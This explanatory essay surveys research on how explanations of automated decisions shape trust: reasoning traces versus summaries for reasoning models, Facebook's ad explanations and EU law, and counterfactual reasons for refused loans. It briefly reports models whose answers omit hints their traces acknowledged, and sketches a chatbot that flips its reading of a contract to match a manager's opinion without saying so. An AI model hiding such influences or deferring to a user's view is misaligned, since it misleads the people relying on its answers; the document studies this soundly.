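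There is still a reasonable case for preferring two-sided explanations. People who saw them accepted 46.9% of wrong answers, compared with 54.0% for people who saw traces, and in medicine or law accepting a wrong answer may do far more harm than rejecting a right one. A larger experiment could confirm that this difference is real, but it would need better objections than the one in the researchers' example. The AI's answer to the integral was correct in that example, and DeepSeek V3 mostly listed mistakes somebody might make, such as getting a sign wrong, without identifying any in the solution. Objections like these fit nearly every answer, so they might make people more cautious without helping them find errors.

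### The explanation people found most helpful

After judging each answer, participants also said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached it. They answered yes for 83.0% of one-sided explanations, 72.4% of two-sided ones, 64.0% of summaries and 56.5% of traces.

One would expect almost the reverse. The traces were the only texts that DeepSeek-R1 wrote while working out its answers. DeepSeek V3 wrote the one-sided explanations from just the problem and DeepSeek-R1's answer, so it had no information about how DeepSeek-R1 had reached that answer. People apparently judged how clearly a text justified the answer, and a tidy proof written afterwards is easier to follow than several pages of false starts.

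Calculations from the published figures show that people found one-sided explanations helpful for 84% of right answers and 82% of wrong ones. For traces, the shares were 62% and 51%. The larger gap for traces might be chance, but it suggests that a bad trace can sometimes put readers off. When a model writes a fresh justification instead, readers don't see the confusion that could have warned them.

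People accepted 86.7% of the answers whose traces they called helpful and 35.6% of the others. Palod and colleagues suggest that a helpful trace leads people to believe that the model reasoned correctly. But participants rated each trace only after deciding whether the answer was right, so that decision could also have influenced the rating. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested deliberately flawed reasoning and found that trust depended mostly on whether people agreed with the model's answer. People who missed an error still reported high trust.

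### Reasoning without the crucial fact

In a larger experiment, visible reasoning made people agree more with an AI that lacked information they had. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) reports the experiment, in which 752 people acted as hiring managers. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both saw ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw a rating for how well the candidate's personality fitted the job. This rating counted most towards the correct decision, and the researchers told participants the AI did not have it.

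Participants decided first, then saw the AI's recommendation, then decided again. One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking. The others watched the AI's reasoning appear word by word, in a brief or a long version.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when both had the same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI when it lacked the personality rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
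| Gain in accuracy from having the personality rating | 18.2% | 16.2% | 15.0% |

Participants agreed with the AI less once they had the missing rating, so they took it into account. But those who saw reasoning agreed about 4 points more often than those who did not. The length of the reasoning made no difference, which suggests that designers can't solve the problem by shortening the reasoning.

Chen, Gao and Liang interpret the smaller gains in accuracy as evidence that people trusted the AI too much and neglected what they knew. This probably explains part of the result, but showing the reasoning also modestly improved accuracy for the first 20 candidates, which left less room for a gain later. Agreement with the AI doesn't by itself show too much trust, because the AI was often right even without the personality rating.

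The reasoning in this experiment was a streamlined rewrite of the original text from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, made to imitate what chatbots show their users. The long version contained three lines of argument, all ending in the same recommendation, whereas a raw trace might have shown the AI wavering between hiring and rejecting a candidate.

In *ReTrace* (2025), a small study of ways to display reasoning traces, some participants reported more doubt after seeing the model hesitate and check itself repeatedly. Most of the others felt more confident because they thought they understood the reasoning better. The questions were easy to verify, and participants judged 17 of 18 answers correctly with the raw trace, so the study can't show whether doubt would have helped them with harder questions.

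### What developers show

Many users never see a raw trace. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for companies that build products on its Claude models, says that no setting returns one. These companies can get a summary written by a different model. On newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, even the summary is off by default, so a product's users see no reasoning unless the company turns the summary on.

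Anthropic gives "preventing misuse" as its reason for summarizing reasoning traces. It says the main benefit of omitting the summaries is that the answer begins to appear sooner. Customers pay for the full trace whether or not they receive a summary. They also receive an encrypted copy of the trace, which they cannot read but send back to continue a conversation. Anthropic may refuse requests that try to make several recent models write their internal reasoning into their answers.

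OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* similarly says that users of two older models, o3 and o4-mini, see the reasoning only in summarised form "for safety". OpenAI treats its open-weight models differently. *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells companies that run these models how to return the raw trace, and adds that OpenAI's own hosted models will not offer this for now.

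A summary can leave out the steps a reader would need to check. The raw trace for the integral in Palod's experiment contained every step of the calculation. The summary replaced most of them with "After performing the necessary calculations" and then gave the result. A participant reading the summary could check the general approach but not the arithmetic.

Answers can also omit influences that the trace mentions. Young searched for words that referred to the hints and found them in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as models suppressing what they had recognised. A simpler explanation is that answers are short and leave out most of the trace. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

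A summary might restore that information or leave it out, and users can't tell which because they have no original to compare it with. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning, but the company, or the model it chose for the task, determines which ideas are key.

Showing summaries instead of traces may matter little to ordinary users who only want to judge an answer. In Palod's experiment, people were right 57.5% of the time with summaries and 60.5% with traces, a small and uncertain difference. It matters more to anyone who wants to test the model. A researcher can still insert hints into questions for a model with hidden traces, but if the summary doesn't mention a hint, she can't tell whether the model or the summariser left it out. She also can't edit the trace to see whether the answer changes. Young could run his test on 12 models because their traces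 were available.

Suppose an employee asks a chatbot whether a contract allows her company to cancel an order, and mentions that her manager thinks it does. The chatbot agrees and cites a clause. The trace might show that it first read the clause the other way and changed its answer because of the manager's opinion. If she sees only the answer, or a summary that omits this, she may show her manager the answer as independent confirmation.

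## Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" explanations

Users who get only a summary of a model's reasoning can't check it against the original. Similarly, people who ask Facebook why they are seeing an advert can't check the answer, because only Facebook and the advertiser know whom the advertiser asked to reach. In *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018) bought Facebook adverts, aimed them at volunteers, and compared Facebook's explanations with the audiences they had chosen.

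### How an advert reaches a person

A targeted advert reaches someone in three steps:

1. The platform infers attributes. Facebook's software turns what people do, such as liking pages or visiting websites, into labels such as "new parents" or "interested in electronic music".
2. The advertiser selects an audience. It can combine attributes, exclude people who have a certain attribute, or upload a list of customers' phone numbers or email addresses.
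3. An auction matches adverts to people. Many advertisers may want to reach the same person, so the platform compares their bids and decides which advert she sees.

At the time of the study, a page called Ad Preferences explained the first step and the "Why am I seeing this?" button explained the second. Neither explained the auction, so the button only partly answered the question on its label. A new mother who saw an advert for prams could learn from the button that the pram maker wanted to reach new parents, but not why she saw this advert instead of one from another company that also wanted to reach them.

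### Buying adverts to learn the true answer

The researchers first wrote a browser extension that recorded the adverts people saw on Facebook and the explanations that came with them. They recruited 35 users, mainly through colleagues and relatives, and collected 26,173 adverts. The data showed what Facebook told people, but not whether it was true.

They then ran 135 campaigns of their own, with harmless adverts for holidays in Saarbrücken or Nice. They bid about three times Facebook's suggested price to make sure the adverts appeared. Ninety-six of the campaigns reached at least one person with the extension.

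The researchers targeted adverts at people with two particular attributes in 51 experiments and three in another 28. Everyone who saw the adverts had all of the chosen attributes, but the explanations in all 79 experiments showed only one of them.

The 35 participants were acquaintances of the researchers, not a representative sample of Facebook's users. This matters less than it would in a study of people's behaviour, because one counterexample is enough to prove that explanations are not always complete. But the experiments can't show how much a typical explanation left out, since that depends on how many attributes other advertisers chose.

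### Incomplete, misleading and incorrect

About three quarters of the explanations had two parts. One stated an attribute that the advertiser had chosen, and the other began "There may be other reasons you're seeing this ad" and listed attributes that the advertiser might have chosen. Andreou and colleagues define their terms with this difference in mind. Let T be the attributes the advertiser chose, U the user's own attributes, S the attributes the explanation states as chosen, and P those it lists as possible. An explanation tailored to one user is then

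- complete if it lists every chosen attribute that applies to her (T ∩ U ⊆ S ∪ P), and otherwise incomplete;
- correct if the advertiser chose everything it lists (S ∪ P ⊆ T);
- incorrect if it states as chosen something the advertiser did not choose (S ⊄ T);
- misleading if everything it states as chosen is true, but it lists a possible attribute that the advertiser did not choose (S ⊆ T, but P ⊄ T).

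Suppose an advertiser chooses expectant parents who are interested in organic food, and sets no location. A woman with both attributes could see any of these explanations:

| Stated as chosen | Listed as possible | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expectant parents, organic food | Nothing | Complete and correct |
| Expectant parents | Nothing | Incomplete but correct |
| Expectant parents | People living in Leeds | Incomplete and misleading |
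| People interested in cars | Nothing | Incomplete and incorrect |

Facebook's explanations often resembled the third row. In 65 experiments the researchers set no location, yet every explanation added that they might want to reach adults living in or near the place where the user was at the time, such as Paris or Saarbrücken. Andreou and colleagues suspect that Facebook's software filled in the user's location whenever the advertiser left it blank.

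The word "may" keeps such a statement from being strictly false, but Facebook had the advertiser's settings and didn't need to guess. A user who read that an advertiser might be looking for people in her town could reasonably have taken this as information about the advertiser.

### Which reason people saw

When the researchers combined attributes of different types, the type determined which one appeared. The table groups their 61 experiments of this kind.

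| What the advertiser combined | What the explanation showed | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| A demographic attribute with any other type | The demographic attribute | 16 |
| Interests with an uploaded customer list | An interest | 36 |
| An interest with a behaviour, with or without a list | The interest | 5 |
| Behaviours with a list | The list | 4 |

The second row is perhaps the most troubling. These people saw the advert partly because the advertiser had their contact details, but the explanation mentioned only an interest such as photography.

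If the attributes were of the same type, the explanation showed the one that the most Facebook users had. For example, it showed "video games", with 915 million people, instead of "photography", with 659 million. This held for all 52 explanations from 23 experiments, though Andreou and colleagues say the results only suggest this rule and do not prove it. Parts of the order of the types are also uncertain because some comparisons rest on only a few experiments.

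An advertiser who knew the rule could use it to hide a sensitive criterion. Suppose a company that sells expensive short-term loans wants to reach people with the invented attribute "recently missed a payment". Facebook classes it as a behaviour, and one million people have it. The company also requires a second behaviour, the use of any mobile device, which was a real attribute that two billion people had. If 95% of the million use a mobile device, the company still reaches 950,000 of them, but the explanation they see says that the company wants to reach people who use mobile devices.

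This explanation is incomplete under the researchers' definitions, but not incorrect or misleading, because the company did choose mobile users. Yet it would give the reader a much worse idea of why she was seeing the advert than a mistaken guess about her location would. Andreou and colleagues showed that the design made it easy for advertisers to do this, though they did not catch any doing it.

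Exclusions never appeared in the explanations. The researchers confirmed this with three campaigns that excluded people with a certain attribute. They cite the news organisation ProPublica, which had shown that advertisers could exclude people by race from housing adverts, which is illegal in the United States. Even a complete explanation would not have helped the people excluded, because they would never have seen the advert it was attached to.

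### Information from data brokers

Data brokers collect personal information from sources such as voter records, surveys and supermarkets. At the time, they supplied 45% of the ready-made attributes that American advertisers could choose on Facebook. These included a person's net worth, use of credit cards and donations to charity, which Facebook would presumably have struggled to work out from its own data.

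When an advertiser used one of these attributes, the explanation named the broker but not the attribute. A user could learn that she saw an advert because of data from the broker Acxiom, but not whether the data concerned her savings or her car. None of the 35 users ever saw a broker's attribute on the Ad Preferences page either. A Facebook representative quoted by ProPublica said the company left these attributes out on purpose because it had not collected the data itself. This is a poor reason from the user's point of view, because Facebook was still selling advertisers the use of the data.

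Even for Facebook's own inferences, the page was vague. It listed an average of 247 attributes per user, nearly all of them interests, and gave a reason for each interest. But 97% of these reasons were unspecific, such as that the user had liked an unnamed page related to the interest. Someone who wanted to stop Facebook from inferring an interest in dieting would not know which page to unlike. The researchers found some evidence that the reasons were true. They created an account that liked 22 pages about politics and television, and Facebook attributed all 27 resulting interests to page likes.

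### Intent and the case for short explanations

Andreou and colleagues write that they do not believe Facebook intentionally made its explanations misleading. Their experiments compared the explanations with the actual targeting, so they could show the design's effect but not why Facebook chose it. Facebook might have shown common attributes because they seemed least likely to alarm people, or because an engineer thought they were the safest choice. It is therefore unclear whether the design was a dark pattern or a pitfall. Facebook deliberately left out brokers' data, but that doesn't prove it meant to deceive anyone.

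There are also good reasons to keep these explanations short. A full list of attributes could overwhelm a user who is just curious, though a regulator looking for discrimination may need it. The auction is even harder to explain, because its result depends on every competing advertiser. Cai, Shenoy and Gupta, who worked on explanations at Facebook's parent company, Meta, say the task is also difficult because the models make unintuitive connections between people's activity and adverts, several models work in a chain, and the explanation has to appear within one or two seconds.

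However, a short explanation doesn't have to show the most common attribute. Andreou and colleagues point out that a rare attribute is usually more informative. In information theory, learning that someone has an attribute shared by a fraction p of people gives −log₂ p bits of information, a measure of how much it narrows down the possibilities. An attribute that 90% of users have gives about 0.15 bits, and one that 1% have gives about 6.6.

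Showing the rarest attribute would also make advertisers lose more of their audience when they mask their targeting. The loan company would have to add an attribute even rarer than a missed payment, and could then reach at most the people with that attribute. Under Facebook's rule, it lost only 5% of its audience by masking.

Sensitivity is another sensible criterion besides rarity, because people may care more about a sensitive attribute than a rare one, though they differ in what they consider sensitive. Andreou and colleagues cite earlier research in which users often considered behaviours more sensitive than demographic attributes, but Facebook's order of attribute types put behaviours last.

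### When the platform chooses the audience

In 2022, Meta introduced Advantage+ audience, a tool that lets advertisers find people without specifying interests or demographic groups. An AI system selects people by their past purchases and browsing, and by how similar users have responded to adverts. Much of the decision has therefore moved from the second step, which the button was built to explain, to Meta's software.

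Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, looked for signs of this in 3,868 adverts that 201 American Facebook users shared. They reasoned that if an advert was for a local business, such as a nearby clinic, its explanation should mention the area or the user's activity. But 67% of local adverts had only a generic explanation, which listed nothing more specific than age, gender, language and a location of the United States.

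A generic explanation may accurately describe what the advertiser chose. If a clinic asked for adults in the United States and left the rest to Meta's AI, the explanation would correctly describe the clinic's request but leave out nearly everything that determined who saw the advert. Castleman and Korolova cannot confirm whether this happened, because Meta does not disclose which adverts use Advantage+.

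They also tested whether people could act on what they learned. Randomly chosen participants told Facebook they wanted to "see less" of adverts about parenting or weight control. The table shows the average share of adverts on the topic before this and about two weeks later.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parenting: used "See less" | 16.3% | 13.9% | −2.4 points |
| Parenting: did not | 13.0% | 19.1% | +6.1 points |
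| Weight control: used "See less" | 3.8% | 11.4% | +7.6 points |
| Weight control: did not | 2.9% | 16.1% | +13.2 points |

The difference between the groups was not significant for either topic (p = 0.229 for parenting and 0.129 for weight control). Castleman and Korolova overstate this result when they call it evidence that the control is ineffective. For both topics, people who used the control did better than those who did not, and with at most 22 adverts per person, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers had also asked many participants to visit websites about their topic, which may be why adverts on weight control increased in both groups.

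### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied in full since February 2024. *A Year Under the DSA* (Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues, 2026) sets out the Act's two main rules on advertising transparency. Article 26 requires platforms to give users "meaningful information", easily reached from the advert, about the main parameters that determined who would see it. Article 39 requires very large platforms, those with more than 45 million users in the EU, to keep a public repository of adverts. The repository must include the main parameters used to target or exclude particular groups.

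People who never saw an advert can look it up in the repository, which they can't do with the button. But both rules refer to "main" parameters, which leaves the platform some room to decide which ones count as main. The lender in the next section can similarly choose which true reasons to give.

### The current explanations

In 2023 Meta extended its explanations beyond the advertiser's choices, adding summaries of how a user's activity on and off its platforms may inform the machine learning models that choose adverts. Pavón (2023), writing for Meta in *Increasing Our Ads Transparency*, says the company hopes to "help people feel more secure and increase our accountability". These aims can conflict, because an explanation that revealed an unwelcome inference would increase Meta's accountability but make the user feel less secure.

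In June 2026, Meta began introducing a second menu item, "About this ad". It shows whether an advertiser used AI to create or substantially edit the advert, and will soon also show who paid for it, where that information is available (Pavón, 2025, update to *Expanding GenAI Transparency for Meta's Ads Products*). This tells users more about where an advert came from, but not why they are seeing it.

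Benzaamia and colleagues examined 48,511 explanations that users in Germany received on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X between 2017 and March 2025. They found that Facebook and Instagram now separate what the advertiser chose from what Meta inferred, which the 2018 explanations did not do clearly. They rated Instagram's explanations the best of the four overall. Almost all of YouTube's explanations were vague, such as "Your activity".

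The researchers classed 98.6% of Facebook's explanations as "precise", meaning that they gave a specific value, such as "aged 18–24". A precise explanation can still be incomplete, because it may leave out five other attributes the advertiser chose. They ran no campaigns on Facebook or Instagram, so they could not repeat the 2018 test. But one old gap certainly remains, because people on an uploaded customer list still don't learn whether the advertiser had their email address or phone number.

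The researchers ran a campaign on YouTube, choosing only a location, France, and letting Google's software find the audience. Google's public repository then listed demographic information and "contextual signals" as the advertiser's choices too, though the researchers had chosen neither. Facebook's 2018 explanations were less definite, as they had only suggested that advertisers might have chosen a location.

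Meta's repository shows only the age, gender and location that an advert targets, so an investigator who looked up the loan company's advert would not learn that its targeting used missed payments and mobile devices. The researchers also could not find 48% of the Facebook adverts they searched for, and they don't know why.

For location, though, the repository was sometimes more detailed than the explanation. In 17% of the matched Instagram adverts, the repository listed a place such as Bielefeld, while the explanation listed only "Germany". If Facebook simplified locations in the same way in the United States, some of the generic explanations in Castleman and Korolova's study may have had nothing to do with AI targeting. The clinic may have chosen its own town, and Facebook may have shown users only the country.

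Benzaamia and colleagues conclude that the platforms' repositories widely fail to comply with the DSA. This is their reading of the law, but the European Commission has reached a similar view about X. The Commission fined X in December 2025, partly because its advertising repository was not transparent or reliably accessible enough for researchers (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). X had 90 working days to correct this (European Audiovisual Observatory, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*).

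The European Commission has also announced a preliminary finding against Meta over scam adverts, but the finding does not concern ad explanations. The Commission's announcement of 3 December 2026, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, describes millions of such adverts on Facebook and Instagram and criticises how Meta assessed and reduced the risk. Some of the adverts used AI-generated images of public figures who had supposedly grown rich from an investment, according to Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026). The finding could lead to a fine of up to 6% of Meta's worldwide turnover. Meta rejects the finding and says it removed more than 159 million scam adverts in 2025.

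An accurate explanation of why a user was in the audience for such an advert would not warn her that it was a scam. The payer's name might, but only if somebody has checked it. Among other improvements, the Commission wants Meta to better verify who is behind adverts.

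## Reasons given for a refused loan

Incomplete explanations of adverts rarely do users much harm, but an incomplete explanation of a refused loan can, because the applicant may spend years acting on it.

Suppose an invented lender scores applicants as follows, with income and debt in thousands of euros:

score = 0.5 × income − debt + 2 × years employed − 8 if the postcode is flagged.

The lender approves anyone who scores at least 30. One applicant earns €40,000, owes €8,000, has worked for her employer for nine years and lives in a flagged postcode. Her score is 20 − 8 + 18 − 8 = 22, so the lender refuses her. Any one of these differences would have given her the missing eight points:

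- earning €16,000 more
- having no debt
- having worked for her employer four years longer
- living in a postcode that the lender has not flagged

All four statements are true, and the lender chooses which to send. If it mentions only the debt, she may pay it off and get the loan next year, but she won't find out that she would have got it immediately if she lived at another address. If the flagged areas are home mostly to one ethnic group, she needs to know this most.

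*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) examines explanations that pick out a few factors and leave out the rest. These include counterfactuals and the "principal reasons" that US law requires lenders to give for refusing a loan. Part of their appeal is that a company can use them to explain a model's decisions, however complex the model, without disclosing it.

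### Advice that assumes too much

The advice to earn €16,000 more leaves out that the raise the applicant needs depends on how long she has been in her job. If she takes a new job at €56,000, her years of employment fall to zero and her score falls to 28 − 8 + 0 − 8 = 12. In a new job, she would need to earn €92,000 to get the loan. If she stays where she is for two years and gets a raise of €8,000, her score is 24 − 8 + 22 − 8 = 30, so half the recommended increase is enough.

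Barocas and colleagues use a similar example to show that these explanations assume people can change one thing without affecting anything else. An applicant who doesn't know that the lender counts years of employment has no reason to avoid changing jobs.

To find the smallest change that would reverse the decision, a program must put euros and years on a common scale. A standard method divides each change by how much people in the training data typically differ on that feature. If incomes typically differ by €8,000 and employment by four years, an extra €16,000 of income counts as two units and four more years of employment as one, so the program recommends waiting. If incomes typically differ by €20,000, the same €16,000 counts as 0.8 units, so the program recommends earning more. Two lenders with the same formula but different customers could therefore give the same woman different advice.

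Neither scale measures how hard the change would be for her, which depends on her circumstances. For example, she may want a new job because it offers better health insurance, which she would give up by following advice to stay with her employer.

The advice also assumes that the lender's model will stay the same, but lenders routinely retrain them. Barocas and colleagues mention a proposal by Wachter and colleagues that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise. Once the applicant cleared her debt as advised, the lender would have to approve her, even if its model had changed. The rule would protect people who act on advice, but the lender could still choose the advice that suited it best.

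Some models' scores also don't rise steadily as an applicant's circumstances improve. A model might give higher scores to people who have spent two to four years in a job than to those who have stayed longer, so someone who follows the advice to wait could wait too long.

### The power to choose the reason

Lenders are supposed to explain refusals partly to restore some of the applicant's autonomy. To choose a useful explanation, however, a lender has to guess what is good for her. It could guess better if it knew about her health, family and plans, but collecting this information would invade her privacy, which is part of her autonomy. Barocas and colleagues call this the autonomy paradox.

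A lawyer has a legal duty to act in the client's interest, but a lender generally has no such duty to an applicant. This is the reply to the objection that people tell lawyers private things and follow advice they don't fully understand, yet nobody thinks this makes them less autonomous.

A lender can also use the choice for its own benefit. Loans come at different interest rates, so a counterfactual has to aim at a particular rate. The lender could tell an applicant that a higher income would qualify her for an expensive loan and not mention that paying off debt would qualify her for a cheap one. She might not realise that a cheaper loan was available. Barocas and colleagues show that an applicant would have trouble detecting this, though they don't show that lenders do it.

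*Explanation Hacking* (Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives the example of a 65-year-old whose loan application fails mainly because of his age. He would also have got the loan with $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income. A bank that prefers advice people can act on will tell him about the debt and income, and he won't learn that his age counted most. The paper compares this to p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses until one gives a significant result. A bank can similarly search thousands of possible counterfactuals for one it likes.

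Sullivan and Kasirzadeh conclude that explanations should help people understand the decision rather than advise them on how to reverse it. This seems right if the bank can give only one explanation, but it could include both the main reason and the advice in the same letter. They also don't provide a method for identifying the main reason, which is difficult.

### When the provider and the recipient want different things

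Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that an explainer's incentives depend on whether the setting is cooperative or adversarial. Developers looking for faults in their own model, or a company building a diagnostic tool with doctors, want the most informative explanation. A bank that refuses a loan is in an adversarial setting. It knows the customer may use its explanation to challenge the decision, so it has an incentive to give one she can't contest.

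According to Bordt and colleagues, the bank can influence the explanation without lying, through four technical choices: the explanation method, its settings, the model, and the data with which the method compares the applicant.

In one test on a standard data set, four methods explained the same prediction about one person's income. One gave age a large weight, while another gave the most weight to capital gains. In another standard data set, of German credit records with 20 features per person, a single method could produce more than 100 counterfactuals for each person.

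The choice of model mattered too. Two models of the German data were right 76% and 74% of the time, but for a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for the first model also worked for the second. A bank could therefore change its explanations by switching to a model that is about as accurate.

The invented lender shows how the comparison data can hide a reason. For a simple sum like its score, SHAP, the method that divides credit among features, gives

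contribution = weight × (applicant's value − average value in the comparison group).

Suppose that the average applicant earns €50,000, owes €10,000 and has eight years of employment, and that a quarter of applicants live in flagged postcodes. In those postcodes, the average income is €46,000 and the other averages are the same. The lender can compare the woman with either group:

| | Compared with all applicants | Compared with applicants from flagged postcodes |
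|---|---|---|
| Income | −5 | −3 |
| Debt | +2 | +2 |
| Years employed | +2 | +2 |
| Postcode | −6 | 0 |

When the lender compares her with all applicants, her postcode counts most heavily against her. When it compares her only with people from similar areas, her postcode disappears from the explanation and low income is the only factor counted against her. The formula, her data and the decision are the same in both columns. The lender could present the narrower comparison as fairer.

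Bordt and colleagues argue that an outside examiner can rarely object to such choices, because each is defensible and there is no correct explanation to compare them with. They accept that the methods measure different things, so some disagreement is natural. But a customer who gets only one explanation won't know that another method would have given a different one.

### What could limit the lender's choice

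To check whether the explanations match the decisions, a regulator must be able to submit test cases to the system. Bordt and colleagues point out that a regulator with this access can ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly. In the invented example, it could resubmit the woman's application with a different postcode and see the refusal become an approval. It could also compare approval rates across ethnic groups.

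This is a good argument against relying on explanations in an audit, but it doesn't help the applicant, who can't submit test cases and needs to know whether to complain. Bordt and colleagues also acknowledge that audits need staff and money, and that researchers don't yet know everything test cases can reveal.

Even a selective explanation may be better than none for a woman who has been refused a loan. The lender can choose among true counterfactuals, but it can't truthfully tell her that three more years of employment would be enough when they wouldn't be. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh describe an argument by Venkatasubramanian and Alfano that people need to know how to reverse important decisions to make long-term plans. If the lender keeps its formula, she will get the loan once she pays off her debt. Bordt and colleagues' conclusion that such explanations are either trivial or harmful in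 adversarial settings therefore seems too strong.

The lender could leave more of the choice to her by sending several counterfactuals or offering a tool for trying out changes, but this would reveal more of its model. She could work out from all four statements that €16,000 of income counts as much as €8,000 of debt, four years of employment or the postcode. If she knew that the score was a simple sum, she would have the entire formula apart from its units. Barocas and colleagues expect companies to resist this for fear that competitors will copy their models or applicants will game them.

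At a minimum, Barocas and colleagues want decision makers to disclose how they generate explanations. A lender that had to disclose its comparison group would find it harder to hide the postcode by switching groups. They also suggest exploring a duty, like a lawyer's, to give explanations that serve the applicant's interests. This duty would address the choice of interest rate more directly, but enforcing it would require someone to work out what the applicant's interests are.

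Another option is to use only models that people can read. Bordt and colleagues consider this the only solution if a society wants to give companies no discretion over their explanations. They expect such models to be harder to misrepresent, but know of no research that tests this in adversarial settings. The invented example suggests a limit to this option. The lender's formula is as readable as a model can be, but the lender could still choose among four reasons because it kept the formula secret.

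### Whether counterfactuals help people succeed next time

A refused applicant can use counterfactuals to plan, unlike the judges who saw them about defendants. In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos tested how well this works, using an internship instead of a loan.

Online participants acted as career counsellors for students whose job applications had failed. Each student had zero to five stars in each of four skills, and a simple model decided whom to hire. The participant saw an explanation of the refusal and chose up to four courses, each adding one star. Three well-chosen courses could be enough to get the student hired.

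Participants also had to get each student hired quickly, because the students were struggling to pay rent. They earned a 5-cent bonus if the student was hired after two semesters, but only 1 cent if it took three. Neither the model that made the decisions nor the program that generated the explanations had information about the course timetable. Some explanations suited the timetable, but following others took three semesters when another combination of courses would have worked in two.

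In each of the three experiments, the researchers compared a ranked list of the three skills that most influenced the model's decision with one other explanation: a counterfactual, a bar chart of each skill's influence, or a pair of counterfactuals. About 100 people took part in each experiment, and everyone saw both explanations. The semester columns count only successful reapplications.

| | Successful reapplications | Semesters when the explanation suited the timetable | Semesters when it did not | Preferred by |
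|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: one counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 | 74% |
| Experiment 1: ranked list | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 | 26% |
| Experiment 2: bar chart | 81.0% | 2.09 | 2.62 | 76% |
| Experiment 2: ranked list | 79.2% | 2.06 | 2.52 | 24% |
| Experiment 3: two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 | 75% |
| Experiment 3: ranked list | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 | 25% |

A single counterfactual gave precise instructions but did not get significantly more students hired than the list did. When it clashed with the timetable, most people followed it anyway, and about nine in ten successful students needed the third semester, compared with about half with the list. People who saw the list wrote more often about the need for speed, and many skipped the most important skill if its courses came too late.

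Two counterfactuals got significantly more students hired than the list. They also worked faster when only one clashed with the timetable (2.13 semesters compared with 2.34), because people could choose the other. When both clashed, people usually followed one of them and lost a semester. So whether two counterfactuals are better than the list depends partly on whether a second refusal is worse than a delay.

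Upadhyay and colleagues consider the clashing timetable the more realistic case, because no lender or employer knows everything that matters in an applicant's life. This is plausible, but they designed the clash themselves, so the experiments show that a counterfactual can mislead people but don't measure how often it does. The participants were also planning for imaginary students, with a few cents at stake.

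The ranked list was also unusually informative, because it accurately showed which skills the model weighted most, in order. A lender in an adversarial setting might send a vaguer list, and nothing in the results suggests that it would do better than a counterfactual.

Most participants preferred the explanation that was slower when the timetable interfered, and many liked having exact numbers to follow. Similarly, people in the cognitive forcing study liked the most effective designs least.

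### Changing the applicant or changing the decision

A counterfactual tells the applicant how she could meet the lender's standard, but it doesn't help her argue that the standard is wrong. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) distinguish this kind of advice from contesting a decision, which requires an explanation, somewhere to complain and a review process.

Researchers analysed 65 submissions that companies, academics, public bodies and others had sent to the Australian government about contesting AI decisions. The submitters disagreed about what the ability to contest a decision involves, but they generally treated it as a protection for individuals and expected the same processes as for human decisions. Most were from academia and business, so their views may not represent those of the people such decisions affect most.

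An appeals process may not work in practice. Lyons and colleagues describe Myers West's survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against the removal of content. Many of them reported difficulties, such as having no instructions or never getting a reply.

*Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) uses interviews with 14 experts on the regulation and design of AI to distinguish complaints to courts from complaints through other channels, and individual challenges from collective ones. Collective challenges could matter a great deal in the case of the invented lender. A single letter that gives debt as the reason for refusal looks reasonable, but if many people from the same area compared their letters and finances, they might notice that people elsewhere with the same finances got loans.

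### What the law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to send refused applicants an adverse-action notice with specific reasons. Lenders usually give no more than four. According to Barocas and colleagues, the regulation requires lenders to disclose the actual reasons and forbids them to leave out a principal one. But official guidance lets them write just "length of residence", without saying whether it was too short or too long.

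The regulation doesn't define a principal reason. One method the official commentary suggests is to compare each part of an applicant's score with the average for all applicants. For the woman in the example, this would single out her postcode and her income. Her debt would not be a principal reason because she owes less than average, even though she could have got the loan by clearing it. Under this method, a notice that mentioned only debt would probably break the rule. But lenders may use other methods, and Barocas and colleagues note that it is unclear whether companies use the suggested ones at all.

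The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees many lenders, issued circulars on AI and these notices in 2022 and 2023. It told lenders that they must give specific reasons however complex their algorithm is, and that ticking the nearest item on a sample form is not enough if it isn't the real reason. In May 2025 the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents and said it would issue new ones only where necessary. Regulation B itself requires lenders to disclose the actual reasons, so the duty does not depend on the circulars.

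In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that seriously affects them. Article 22 also lets them ask for human intervention and contest the decision. Lawyers long disagreed about whether these rules gave people a right to an explanation.

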